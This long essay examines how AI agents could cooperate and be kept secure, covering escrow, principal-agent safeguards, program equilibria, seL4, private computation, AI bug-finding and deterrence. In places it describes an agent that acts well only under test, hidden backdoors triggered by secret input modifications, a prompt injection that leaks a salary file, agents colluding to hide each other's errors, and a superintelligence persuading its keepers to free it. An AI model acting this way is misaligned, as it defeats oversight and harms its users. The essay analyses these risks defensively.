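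The usual solution is escrow, in which both parties give their contributions to a third party, who passes them on only when both have arrived. A smart contract, an idea Nick Szabo proposed in the 1990s, is a program that can do this job. It would take both contributions and release them together or, if one had not arrived by Friday, return the other. On a blockchain, neither Alice nor Bob could alter the program once it was running. Neither would need to trust the other, or to threaten a lawsuit that would cost more than the work is worth.

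A smart contract can verify a payment, but it relies on someone to report whether a laptop works, and that person may lie. AMIX, an online market for information designed in the 1980s, had a sensible compromise. It paid consultants automatically after thirty days unless the buyer objected, in which case arbitrators decided. Most deals would never reach an arbitrator, but the system still needs one that both sides accept.

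### Six safeguards for one purchase

Handing a purchase to an assistant creates what economists call a principal-agent problem. The principal, in this case the librarian, wants something done, while the agent that does it may have other interests and knows things she does not. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies both the economics of this problem and the common law of agency to AI. The Foresight Institute chapter lists six techniques that a principal can use and recommends combining them, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. In the laptop purchase they might work like this:

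| Technique | What the librarian does | What it misses | What covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Chooses an assistant with a good record | Its maker may have changed the model since | Monitor: she checks its first few purchases closely |
| Inspect | Reads its instructions and settings | She cannot read the model itself | Permit: she limits the damage it can do |
| Permit | Caps spending at $8,000 | A bad deal for $7,900 | Reward: she removes the motive for one |
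| Explain | Lists the software the laptops must run | Something she forgot to mention | Monitor: she reviews the order before it goes out |
| Reward | Pays a flat fee and forbids commissions from sellers | Honest mistakes | Explain: she gives clearer instructions |
| Monitor | Tests every laptop on arrival | The money may already be gone | Permit: escrow holds payment until the tests are done |

The spending cap shows why a combination is necessary. It is a security measure that blocks an assistant from spending $20,000, but it doesn't stop an assistant from steering schools to an overpriced seller to earn its maker a commission, because that purchase is within the rules. More generally, according to the chapter, whoever designs the permissions also has to ask what the agent would gain by misbehaving.

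Combining techniques helps only if they fail on different occasions. If two checks each miss one bad purchase in ten, and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. But if both rely on the seller's description of the laptops, together they may still miss one in ten. The risk of shared failures is greater when the librarian uses a second AI to monitor the first, especially if both are copies of the same model and have the same blind spots.

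Rewards also work differently for AI systems. An employee keeps her bonus, but today's assistants have no bank account and no use for money, so a payment affects the company that makes the assistant. The nearest thing to a reward for the model is the feedback its developers use in training, and the librarian has almost no influence over that. For her, rewarding an assistant therefore mostly means choosing between companies.

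Monitoring becomes harder when the assistant delegates in turn. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out that a supervisor that relies on watching its sub-agents has to assume that it can check their work with little effort and that they have no reason to distort what they reveal. Delegation tends to undermine both assumptions. The librarian can switch on twenty laptops in an afternoon, but she cannot easily find out whether a sub-agent compared two hundred sellers or stopped at the third.

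The law already recognises some of these safeguards. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), principals in the United States may be liable for negligent hiring if they take on an agent without investigating how it works, and for negligent supervision if they fail to keep a reasonable watch on it. These duties correspond fairly closely to selecting and monitoring, but they apply to services. Harm caused by a defective product brings strict liability, under which courts do not consider how careful anyone was, so liability depends heavily on whether a court regards an AI assistant as a service or a product.

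### Programs that read each other

Escrow requires something that both parties trust to hold their contributions. Two agents might manage without it if each could read how the other makes decisions. The study of such agents, known as open-source game theory, relies heavily on the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose, and receive these payoffs, with Alice's first:

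| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for Bob, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob each send a program to play for them, and that each program can read the other's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can then be stable. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players send it, both get 3. If Alice sends anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by replacing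 only their own program. The cooperation doesn't depend on reputation, a second round or a court. Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Neither player gains by cooperating with a program that always defects.

The weakness of this program is that it compares text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect, although comments don't change what a program does. They will also defect if Alice writes hers in Python and Bob writes his in C++. Agents from different companies would hardly ever cooperate if they had to have identical source code.

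*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. Its agents had unlimited time to reason, and Critch extended the idea to programs with limited reasoning. His FairBot searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so no program can get FairBot to cooperate while defecting against it.

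When FairBot meets FairBot, the two programs cooperate, provided they can search for long enough proofs. This result is not obvious, because each program seems to be waiting for the other, like Alice's and Bob's agents with their shared work. Critch reports that he saw dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as he did.

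The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement, and both programs find that proof and cooperate. Alice's and Bob's agents get stuck because they wait for an event that one of them has to bring about first, whereas the FairBots wait for a proof, which can exist before either has acted. It also doesn't matter who wrote the FairBots or in which language, as long as each cooperates when it finds such a proof.

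*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also examines a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. It never exploits another program. Two copies of it defect against each other, because the statement "both defect" would be true if it were provable, and Löb's theorem then implies that it is provable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) resolves what happens when the suspicious program meets the trusting one, which Critch and colleagues had left open. In the proof system used there, the suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates, so with the payoffs above the suspicious program gets 5 and the trusting one gets 0.

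These results suggest that readable code is powerful but risky. Experts misjudge what two programs will do together even when each is only a few lines long, so people writing real contracts in this style would need software to work out the consequences. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, which took about 159,000 lines of code.

Duclaux and colleagues also provide some evidence about which equilibrium a population would reach. They simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. When the programs had full access to one another's code, every population sampled ended in complete cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the programs, and the simulation could not produce new ones that were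 better at cheating.

### What a neural network can promise

The main objection to applying open-source game theory to AI, and a strong one, is that real agents are much harder to read than a program a few lines long. A language model's decision depends on billions of weights, and no part of them states a rule like "cooperate if the other side does". Its owner could publish every weight and still leave others unable to tell how it will act. Even for short programs, the proof search is mostly a theoretical device. The simple version in Critch and colleagues goes through every possible string in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of fifty symbols gives about 10<sup>170</sup> strings of a hundred characters. They expect their results to hold for more efficient search methods too, but no search method will help if the decision rule is unreadable.

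Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side observes, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a model from the outside may not be enough to avoid this result, because an agent that can tell tests from real use can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere.

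Imperfect inspection can still support cooperation. Suppose honest programs always pass an inspection, programs planning to cheat fail it with probability *d*, and each side cooperates with whatever passes. A cheating program gets 5 when it passes and 1 when it fails, which averages 5 − 4*d*, while an honest program gets 3. Cheating has no advantage once *d* reaches one half. But if a successful cheat got 101 instead of 5, the inspection would have to catch 98 per cent of cheats. Inspection of moderate quality may therefore be good enough for everyday trade but nearly useless against an agent with one chance to steal a fortune. In experiments with partial information by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation likewise generally rose as the programs learned more about each other, except in narrow ranges where they knew little.

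Current verification methods can prove, for example, that no slight change to a particular picture will alter how a fairly small neural network labels it. A promise to deliver good work in return for payment is a much broader claim, because it covers situations that nobody has listed in advance.

It is more practical to enforce the promise outside the model. An ordinary program can hold the money and release it on stated conditions, and other people can read that program or prove things about it. The model decides whether to enter the deal but cannot break it afterwards. This works for anything a program can hold, such as money, files or access rights, if the computer running the program is secure, but not for promises of effort, honesty or secrecy, which depend on what the model does later.

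Tennenholtz's crude program suits neural networks better than its successors do, because it only needs to compare two programs, not understand them. Two agents could exchange short digital fingerprints of their weights to confirm that they are the same model. But agents that work for different people have different instructions, so two copies of a model are not the same program for the purposes of a deal if one is told to get the lowest price and the other the highest.

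### Boundaries instead of shared preferences

Agents that cannot read each other may still coordinate if each can guess what the other expects. Duettmann gives the example of states fighting over territory, which may settle on a river as the border because each side knows the other also finds it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often converge on such landmarks, now called Schelling points or focal points, even without communicating.

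Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* describes Critch's proposal that boundaries could play this part for AI agents. Cells, people, communities and computer systems all have physical or informational boundaries. Agents would coordinate on which boundaries to respect, rather than combine everyone's preferences into a single goal. Each party would then have a protected fallback, because it could refuse every deal on offer and keep what lay inside its boundary.

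This idea is appealing because it requires so little knowledge. A purchasing assistant does not have to understand what a hospital wants to stay out of its computers. Duettmann cites the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which ended a religious war by letting each state settle religious practice within its own borders, so nobody had to decide which religion was right. But the treaty also made outside powers responsible for defending the settlement, so the peace did not rely on an obvious line alone.

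Pollution is a harder case. Suppose a factory discharges waste into a river, causing $80,000 of damage a year to a farm downstream, and a filter would cost $50,000 a year. The farmer thinks the waste crosses his boundary, while the factory owner thinks that what she does on her own land is within hers. If the farmer has a right to clean water, she will pay for the filter. If she has a right to discharge waste, he can pay her between $50,000 and $80,000 a year to install it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that, when bargaining costs little, the filter will be installed under either rule. But the farmer is at least $50,000 a year worse off if the owner has the right to discharge waste. AI negotiators could greatly reduce the cost of bargaining, but they cannot give either party a protected fallback while the two disagree about what that fallback is. A ban on anything crossing a boundary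 would settle the dispute, but it would also outlaw every chimney and car.

Personal data has even fewer natural borders. If Anna lets an assistant read her email, it also reads Ben's messages to her, and Ben may have refused to let any AI read them. A person who publishes her genome reveals part of her brother's. A shop that correctly guesses a customer's illness from her purchases has not entered anything that belongs to her, though she may well feel that it has. Agents could probably converge on some convention in each case, but to choose a fair one, somebody would have to weigh Anna's interests against Ben's, the sort of comparison the proposal was meant to avoid.

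Boundaries are more useful against the worst actions. Killing people, breaking into computers and emptying bank accounts all cross lines that hardly anyone disputes, and agents that reliably respected only those lines would be much safer than agents that respected none. But respecting those lines would offer no protection against gradual disempowerment, which can happen through deals that cross no boundary.

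### Partners who exclude people

FairBot defects against people because they have no source code from which it could prove that they will cooperate. Two FairBots that play each other get 3 each, while a person who plays against one gets 1 if she defects and 0 if she cooperates. This happens even if nobody designs the program to be hostile to people. It is one way the Foresight Institute chapter's warning about AI agents and binding commitments could come true.

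A person can partly solve the problem by committing money to a smart contract, a program that releases it on fixed conditions. A machine can check the contract, even though it cannot read her intentions. This would let her trade on terms closer to those available to machines. But she needs money to deposit, so this helps the rich more than the poor, and she can't back out if circumstances change.

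An agreement between the agents may also be bad for everyone else. In the story that gives the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects cooperate by refusing to confess, which weakens the prosecutor's case. If the agents are supposed to check each other's work, the payoff of 3 that each receives may be its reward for hiding the other's mistakes. The Foresight Institute call acknowledges that systems which make cooperation easier can also make collusion and manipulation easier.

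An agent can also use a commitment to extract concessions. Suppose Alice publishes her program first. It cooperates at random half the time with a program that always cooperates, and defects against every other program. If Bob replies with a program that always cooperates, they each get 3 in half the rounds, and in the other half Alice gets 5 and Bob gets nothing. On average she gets 4 and he gets 1.5. Any other reply gives him at most 1, so he does best to accept. Both do better than under mutual defection, so the result counts as Pareto-preferred by that comparison, as does the sale of a house for a bottle of water.

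Bob could protect himself by committing earlier to defect against anyone who cooperates less than fully. But if he and Alice both commit before reading each other's programs, he refuses her demand and they get 1 each permanently. Each has a reason to commit as early as possible, when they know least about the other. People also make conflicting commitments, but they can usually back down.

Many human threats are hollow because the person making them can back down. A blackmailer who threatens to burn down a shop gains nothing by doing it once the owner has refused to pay, so the owner may doubt that he will. A program that nobody can stop removes this doubt because it would carry out the threat anyway. The legal scholar Tom Bell, whom the Foresight Institute chapter cites in a footnote, fears that decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on smart contracts, could behave like unstoppable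 swarms of locusts if people set them up for malicious ends.

Courts refuse to enforce extortion, but a smart contract carries out whatever its code specifies. Giving someone the power to halt a malicious contract would help, but they could also use that power to break an honest promise. Arbitrators whom both parties choose in advance are a reasonable compromise for a sale of laptops, but they don't help the victim of a threat, who never agreed to the contract or chose the arbitrators.

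## Secure and private computing as a precondition

Software that enforces rules, such as a smart contract, is only as secure as the operating systems and chips it runs on, because a thief who can break into them can steal without negotiating. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat computer security as a precondition for all their other proposals. They expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread, so that some people will release AGIs outside any agreement. These AGIs will often be able to find weaknesses in the software they encounter.

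Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) gives an example. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that show a website belongs to a particular bank. Until the developers patched it, a purchasing assistant could have paid a thief even while following every term of its contract.

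Everyday trade does not strictly require secure computers. People do business on insecure ones all the time, because most losses are small and banks can reverse many fraudulent payments. The argument that security is a precondition is much more convincing for agreements that nobody can reverse, or when attackers could break into millions of machines at once.

### One file and one purse

Most operating systems give a program the permissions of the person who started it. If the librarian who is buying laptops starts an assistant on her computer, it can open, change or delete anything that she can. A seller's web page might contain hidden text telling the assistant to attach the staff salary file to its next message. The assistant may mistake this for an instruction from her, and the operating system will let it open the file because she has permission to. Engineers call a program that misuses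 its authority this way a confused deputy. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, writes that every mainstream operating system is vulnerable to this problem.

Capability-based security, which dates from the 1960s, avoids it. A capability is a reference to one particular thing, combined with the right to use it in certain ways. Programs cannot guess or forge capabilities, so a program can act only on what somebody has handed to it. The objects in Miller and Drexler's software markets follow much the same rule. The laptop purchase would go like this:

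1. The librarian gives the assistant a read-only reference to the file that lists her requirements.
2. She also gives it a reference to a "purse", a small program that can draw on the school's account but stops paying once the total reaches $8,000.
3. The assistant hires a second agent to arrange delivery and gives it a weaker reference, to a purse limited to $200. It cannot pass on any right that it does not have.
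4. When the laptops arrive, she revokes the references, which also cancels the delivery agent's purse.

The hidden text can still confuse the assistant, but without a reference to the salary file, the assistant cannot open it. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the authority its current task needs. It works equally well against mistakes and malice, so the librarian doesn't have to know the assistant's goals.

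Like any spending cap, the principle does not prevent harm within the task. The assistant can still reveal her requirements to any seller it can write to. Somebody also has to work out what each task needs, which is tedious. A user who gets twenty requests for permission a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

### What the seL4 proof covers

Capabilities protect nobody if an attacker can get around the kernel, the part of an operating system that enforces them and has full control of the hardware. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, and mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. seL4, the kernel he presented to Foresight's seminar group, has only 10,000 to 12,000, because it leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to separate programs. By the same rule, seL4 would still have 10 to 36 bugs, so its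 developers set out to prove that it had none.

The main proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. Further proofs show that the specification enforces confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means a program on seL4 can read or alter another program's data, or use up its memory, only if it has the capability to do so. Another step checks that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code. The first proof of correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work.

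seL4 has also done well in practice. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

Peterson and colleagues argue that formal security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, so a system proven secure today should stay secure after AGI arrives. They are right that intelligence cannot make a true theorem false, but a more intelligent attacker is better at finding weaknesses the theorem does not cover.

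seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists many of these. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They assume that the hardware works as described, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The confidentiality proof ignores timing, although a program can sometimes work out a secret from how long an operation takes. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only to a single processor core, and that an attacker can make some memory chips misbehave by accessing them too intensively.

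Recent seL4 releases suggest looking for flaws at the edges of what has been proved. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed several problems that engineers found while extending the proofs to a new configuration. For the next version, described in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and audited code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic had reported a number of the problems. This is good evidence for formal proof, but also a reason not to assume that "proved secure" applies to the whole computer.

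Some gaps would remain even if the kernel's proof covered every line. The specification itself can be wrong. If it limits each payment from the librarian's purse to $8,000 instead of limiting the total, a verified purse will still allow repeated payments of $8,000. People can also hand their capabilities to a fraudster. Peterson and colleagues find it implausible that a confined superintelligence could talk its keepers into releasing it. This is probably the weakest assumption in their case, since ordinary criminals talk people out of their passwords every day.

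### Computing on data that nobody may see

Many useful agreements require the parties to combine information they don't want to show each other. A hospital may want to improve an AI model without revealing its patients' records, while the model's owner doesn't want to reveal the weights. Several methods allow this, but they all protect less than they first appear to.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Say a clinic wants an outside computer to add 40 and 25 without revealing either number to it. The clinic chooses two random secret numbers, 713 and 508, and adds them to its data, which gives 753 and 533. The computer adds these to get 1,286 and keeps only the last three digits, 286. The clinic does the same with its secret numbers, which sum to 1,221, and subtracts the resulting 221 from 286 to get the answer, 65. The numbers the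 computer receives reveal nothing about the clinic's data, because 753 and 533 could each stand for any number from 0 to 999.

Practical schemes don't need a new secret for every number, and many can multiply as well as add, which is enough in principle for any calculation. But they hide each number with a little random noise, which grows with every operation and takes a lot of computing to remove.

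The Foresight Institute chapter on AI describes a use of encrypted computation suggested by Andrew Trask, a researcher in private machine learning. Alice encrypts her neural network and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his data without being able to read the network. She decrypts the result, encrypts it again with a different key and sends it to Carol. Alice keeps control of her network, and Bob and Carol keep control of their data. But a trained network can memorise parts of its training data, so Alice might still recover some of Bob's records from it.

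Secure multi-party computation splits each secret among several computers. In the next example, two clinics want to know how many patients they have in total, and each divides its number into three random-looking shares. All sums keep only the last two digits:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic's 50 patients | 17 | 62 | 71 | 50 |
| Second clinic's 30 patients | 45 | 8 | 77 | 30 |
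| Each server's total | 62 | 70 | 48 | 80 |

Each server adds the two shares it holds, and the three totals add up to 80. The shares reveal how many patients each clinic has only if all three servers pool them, so privacy depends on at least one server keeping its shares from the others. Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and neural networks require an enormous number of multiplications.

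Trusted hardware instead runs the program in a sealed area of the processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement of which program is running there, and a hospital can check the signature before sending any data. Inside the sealed area, the program works on unencrypted data, so it runs at nearly full speed.

In federated learning, data stays with its owner. Hospitals, for example, each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which averages them. If three hospitals propose changing a weight by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5, it rises by 0.2. The changes can reveal information about the records, so careful designs also hide each hospital's changes from the coordinator, for example by splitting them into secret shares. The hospitals normally see the whole model, so federated learning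 does little to help a model owner keep the weights secret.

The Foresight Institute chapter called large-scale use of such techniques "prohibitively expensive", which was fair for the purely cryptographic ones. In 2024 Jiawen Zhang and colleagues reported that one homomorphically encrypted run took 37.3 seconds for a model based on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that a graphics processor normally runs in milliseconds. Ye Dong and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLaMA-7B, also small by current standards, took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) using three-server computation. At that rate, an answer of 200 tokens would take almost 17 hours. Newer methods are presumably faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster than these to compete with ordinary computing.

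The other two techniques add much less overhead. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the sealed mode of Nvidia's H100 processors slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7 per cent. Federated learning's main overhead is communication. The changes to a model with seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so sending them once over a 100-megabit-per-second line takes about 19 minutes.

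Trusted hardware is therefore the only one of these techniques that could plausibly protect both the data and the weights of a frontier model today, but it requires the most trust in other people's engineering. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a flaw in Caliptra, a component meant to ensure that a chip starts only approved software. The flaw could have allowed unverified software to run. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which complicates the case for local compute. Owning a computer protects the owner's secrets, but it also gives the owner the physical access needed to extract other people's secrets from it.

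### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Outside evaluators can already test a model without seeing its weights, by sending it questions over the internet. But they can't be sure that the company is answering with the model it sells to everyone else. The company can also read the questions and train its next model to answer them.

Trusted hardware could help with both problems. The company would publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. It would then load the encrypted weights into the sealed area of a processor, and the evaluator would load her encrypted questions. A program that both sides had inspected would run the test and release only the score, with the chip's signature on the fingerprint and the program. Customers could later ask for a signature showing that the service they use runs a model with the same fingerprint. Similar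 signatures appear in proposals for verifying how companies use their chips.

The Foresight Institute chapter suggests that such tests could support what Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The chapter describes these as systems in which interested parties agree on standards and hold each other to them. In the chapter's version, developers test their own models and share only the results. This is simpler, but without a signed record, an evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the right test on the right model.

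A model can score well on an evaluation and still contain a hidden back door. *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023) summarises a talk in which Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford described models that give a desired answer whenever someone makes a secret modification to the input. The people who train such a model can hide the mechanism in choices that look random. An evaluator who doesn't know the modification is very unlikely to discover it by asking ordinary questions, however many she asks. Secret weights make the back door even harder to find, because she can't inspect them for anything suspicious.

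### Growing a secure system inside an insecure one

Engineers have known how to build much safer computers since the 1960s and 1970s, but hardly anyone uses them. Peterson and colleagues blame economics more than ignorance. Trillions of dollars' worth of software already depends on insecure foundations, and nobody wants to rebuild it. They report a rule of thumb that a security mechanism is unlikely to spread if it costs even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative.

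Small companies also have little reason to be the first to adopt more secure systems. Attackers mostly go after bigger targets, so a new company can follow the usual practices and spend its money on the product. By the time it is worth attacking, it can afford to manage the risks of its insecure systems without fixing them. Peterson and colleagues don't expect a major breach to change this. They think frightened managers would spend even more on familiar methods that don't work, because unfamiliar ones would look too risky in an emergency.

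Hardware is even harder to secure, because a manufacturer could build a secret trapdoor into a chip and no proof about the software would reveal it. Peterson and colleagues suggest loading an open processor design onto reconfigurable chips, with a different random layout each time, so that no trapdoor could be in the right place for most of the layouts. They estimate that this would make the processor at least ten times slower. Ethereum, which gets its reliability from having many participants repeat the same work, is at least ten thousand times slower than that.

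Their answer to the adoption problem is "genetic takeover", a term from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that life began with a simpler genetic material that DNA and its relatives later replaced. The new system starts inside the old one and does something useful without competing with it directly. It spreads until people can move over to it and the old system becomes obsolete, as happened when personal computers replaced mainframes. Building codes work similarly when they require owners to reinforce a house against earthquakes during other renovations, instead of demolishing every unsafe house at once.

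seL4 makes this possible because it can run the whole of Linux in a sealed compartment beside newer, safer programs. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 for embedded devices, which can run old Linux device drivers in compartments until somebody replaces them. Replacing them may be easier than it sounds. A second-year student wrote a fast network driver for LionsOS in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. The compartment protects everything outside it but not what is inside. If the librarian keeps all her email in an old Linux compartment, anyone who breaks into the compartment can read it.

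In 2017, industry had not widely adopted any of the projects that Peterson and colleagues favoured. Since 2024 the Chinese manufacturer NIO has sold electric cars that use seL4. This is progress, but a carmaker can choose nearly all the software in a car, whereas an office computer has to run whatever its users need. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes", and writes that most successful users so far either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. He thinks LionsOS and similar systems are quickly removing the need for such expertise.

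### AI that finds and repairs flaws

Peterson and colleagues predicted that attackers would get software that could find new flaws by itself, probably before AGI. They thought this would finally make the world hostile enough that insecure systems would lose out to secure ones, though it might destroy much existing software first. Software that finds flaws by itself now exists, and so far it finds them much faster than people repair them.

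Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives figures as of 22 May 2026. Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed about nine in ten, although Anthropic had probably sent them the best candidates. The projects' maintainers had received 1,596 reports and adopted 97 fixes. The number of fixes should have risen since, because repairs take time. However, some maintainers asked Anthropic to hold back further reports until they had dealt with the first ones, according to *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* on the Swedish electronics news site etn.se.

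Attacks have become cheap. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic developed an attack that takes full control of a computer through a known flaw in the Linux kernel, in under a day and for less than $2,000 of computing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model also turned known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks in 72.4 per cent of trials, while an earlier model did so in less than 1 per cent. The Firefox test removed the browser's other defences, and nobody outside Anthropic has repeated it.

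The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is more encouraging for defenders. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools to remove two or three hundred bugs. A scan with Mythos Preview then produced five "confirmed vulnerabilities", but the maintainers accepted one, which they gave the lowest severity rating. Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Another possible explanation is that well-maintained code eventually runs out of flaws that current AI can find. If so, repeated AI audits could make old software considerably safer without any takeover, at least where someone has time to fix the flaws.

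AI may do more for security by reducing the human effort that proofs require. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, averaging about 1.5 million lines of proof per library. People don't need to read these proofs, because a fairly small program can check every step. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the human effort behind seL4's proof made sense only for software that many people would reuse. If AI can do most of that work, it largely removes this limit, which is one of the main reasons verified systems have remained small and rare.

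People still have to decide what the machine should prove. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke an unwritten rule about how the software should behave. According to Help Net Security, the model found 11 by reviewing the code alone and 20 when researchers also told it the rule. Memory may have helped, because recent models recognised most of the older bugs without seeing any code. Even so, maintainers who write their rules down will probably get much more help from AI than those who don't. A hospital's accounts staff are best placed to write the rules for an agent that handles its payments, but few of them have ever seen a formal specification.

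## Whether many AI systems can keep one another in check

Even a perfectly secure computer will carry out harmful orders from an authorised user. Formally verified security could keep intruders out of a government's AI systems, but it wouldn't stop the government from using those systems to track its critics. Foresight's writers rely on AI systems with other owners to counter that danger. Drexler suggested in 1986 that AI systems could control one another, as institutions already do.

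### Dividing power

The classic argument comes from James Madison, one of the framers of the United States Constitution, who wrote that government would need no controls if angels ran it. Since people run it, the framers gave each official only the powers the job required and set institutions against one another. This makes government slower, but according to the Foresight Institute chapter on AI, the slowness is worth accepting to avoid something much worse. The same approach is attractive for AI because no single system has to have the right goals. It may be enough that systems with bad goals have different ones and obstruct one another.

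Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar argument in August 2026. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* describes a case in which only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, one far beyond human ability. That person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had such a lawyer, courts would be fairer than they are now. Likewise, the sole owner of a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair the world's software.

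The lawyer example is persuasive mostly because of the judge. Two equally good lawyers produce a fair result when both obey a court that neither controls. Without a court, equally matched opponents may just as easily end up in a feud. Meta also has a commercial interest in the argument. Fortune (2026) notes that the company has long favoured open models and has struggled to keep up with rivals that do not favour them.

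The alternative also has unattractive versions. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, once speculated about an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people based on the systems' own criteria for what to reward. *All Watched Over* (2026) compares such an "AI parent", on which people would remain dependent indefinitely, to a benevolent dictator.

### Reasons to strike first

A situation has first-strike instability if each side does better by attacking before the other can. The Foresight Institute chapter warns that a race to AGI could create this instability, even if nobody can build AGI, because states act on what they believe.

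Suppose a government considers losing its independence ten times as bad as fighting a war now, and is sure that an attack would stop the rival's project. It then does better to attack if it thinks the chance of a takeover is above 10 per cent. If the true chance is zero but its intelligence service estimates 15 per cent, it will start a war to prevent a takeover that was never going to happen. The rival can do the same calculation and may attack first to avoid being attacked.

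The chapter's remedy is to keep any takeover from looking plausible, by spreading AI among many parties and protecting the things an AI could attack. A government has no reason to go to war over a rival's more capable AI if that AI cannot break into computers or command weapons. But spreading AI among many parties reassures governments only if they can see that it has happened. Ten competing laboratories in one country may look like a single national project from abroad.

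Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share the fear but treat it as a safeguard. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that threatens to produce a superintelligence, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds a superintelligence will either keep control of it, which threatens its rivals, or lose control of it, which threatens everyone. Rivals have a motive for sabotage in both cases, and the threat of a cyberattack might be enough to deter the project. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a national project to win a monopoly on superintelligence because it would invite such sabotage.

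Foresight's writers want to ensure that nobody has a reason to attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the threat of attack credible so that nobody tries for a takeover. MAIM needs only a few states with good spies and hackers, whereas voluntary cooperation needs secure computers, new institutions and much patience. But MAIM depends on states correctly judging their rivals' progress, and the earlier calculation shows how harmful an error can be. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, but make its success conditional on "the right set of stabilizing measures".

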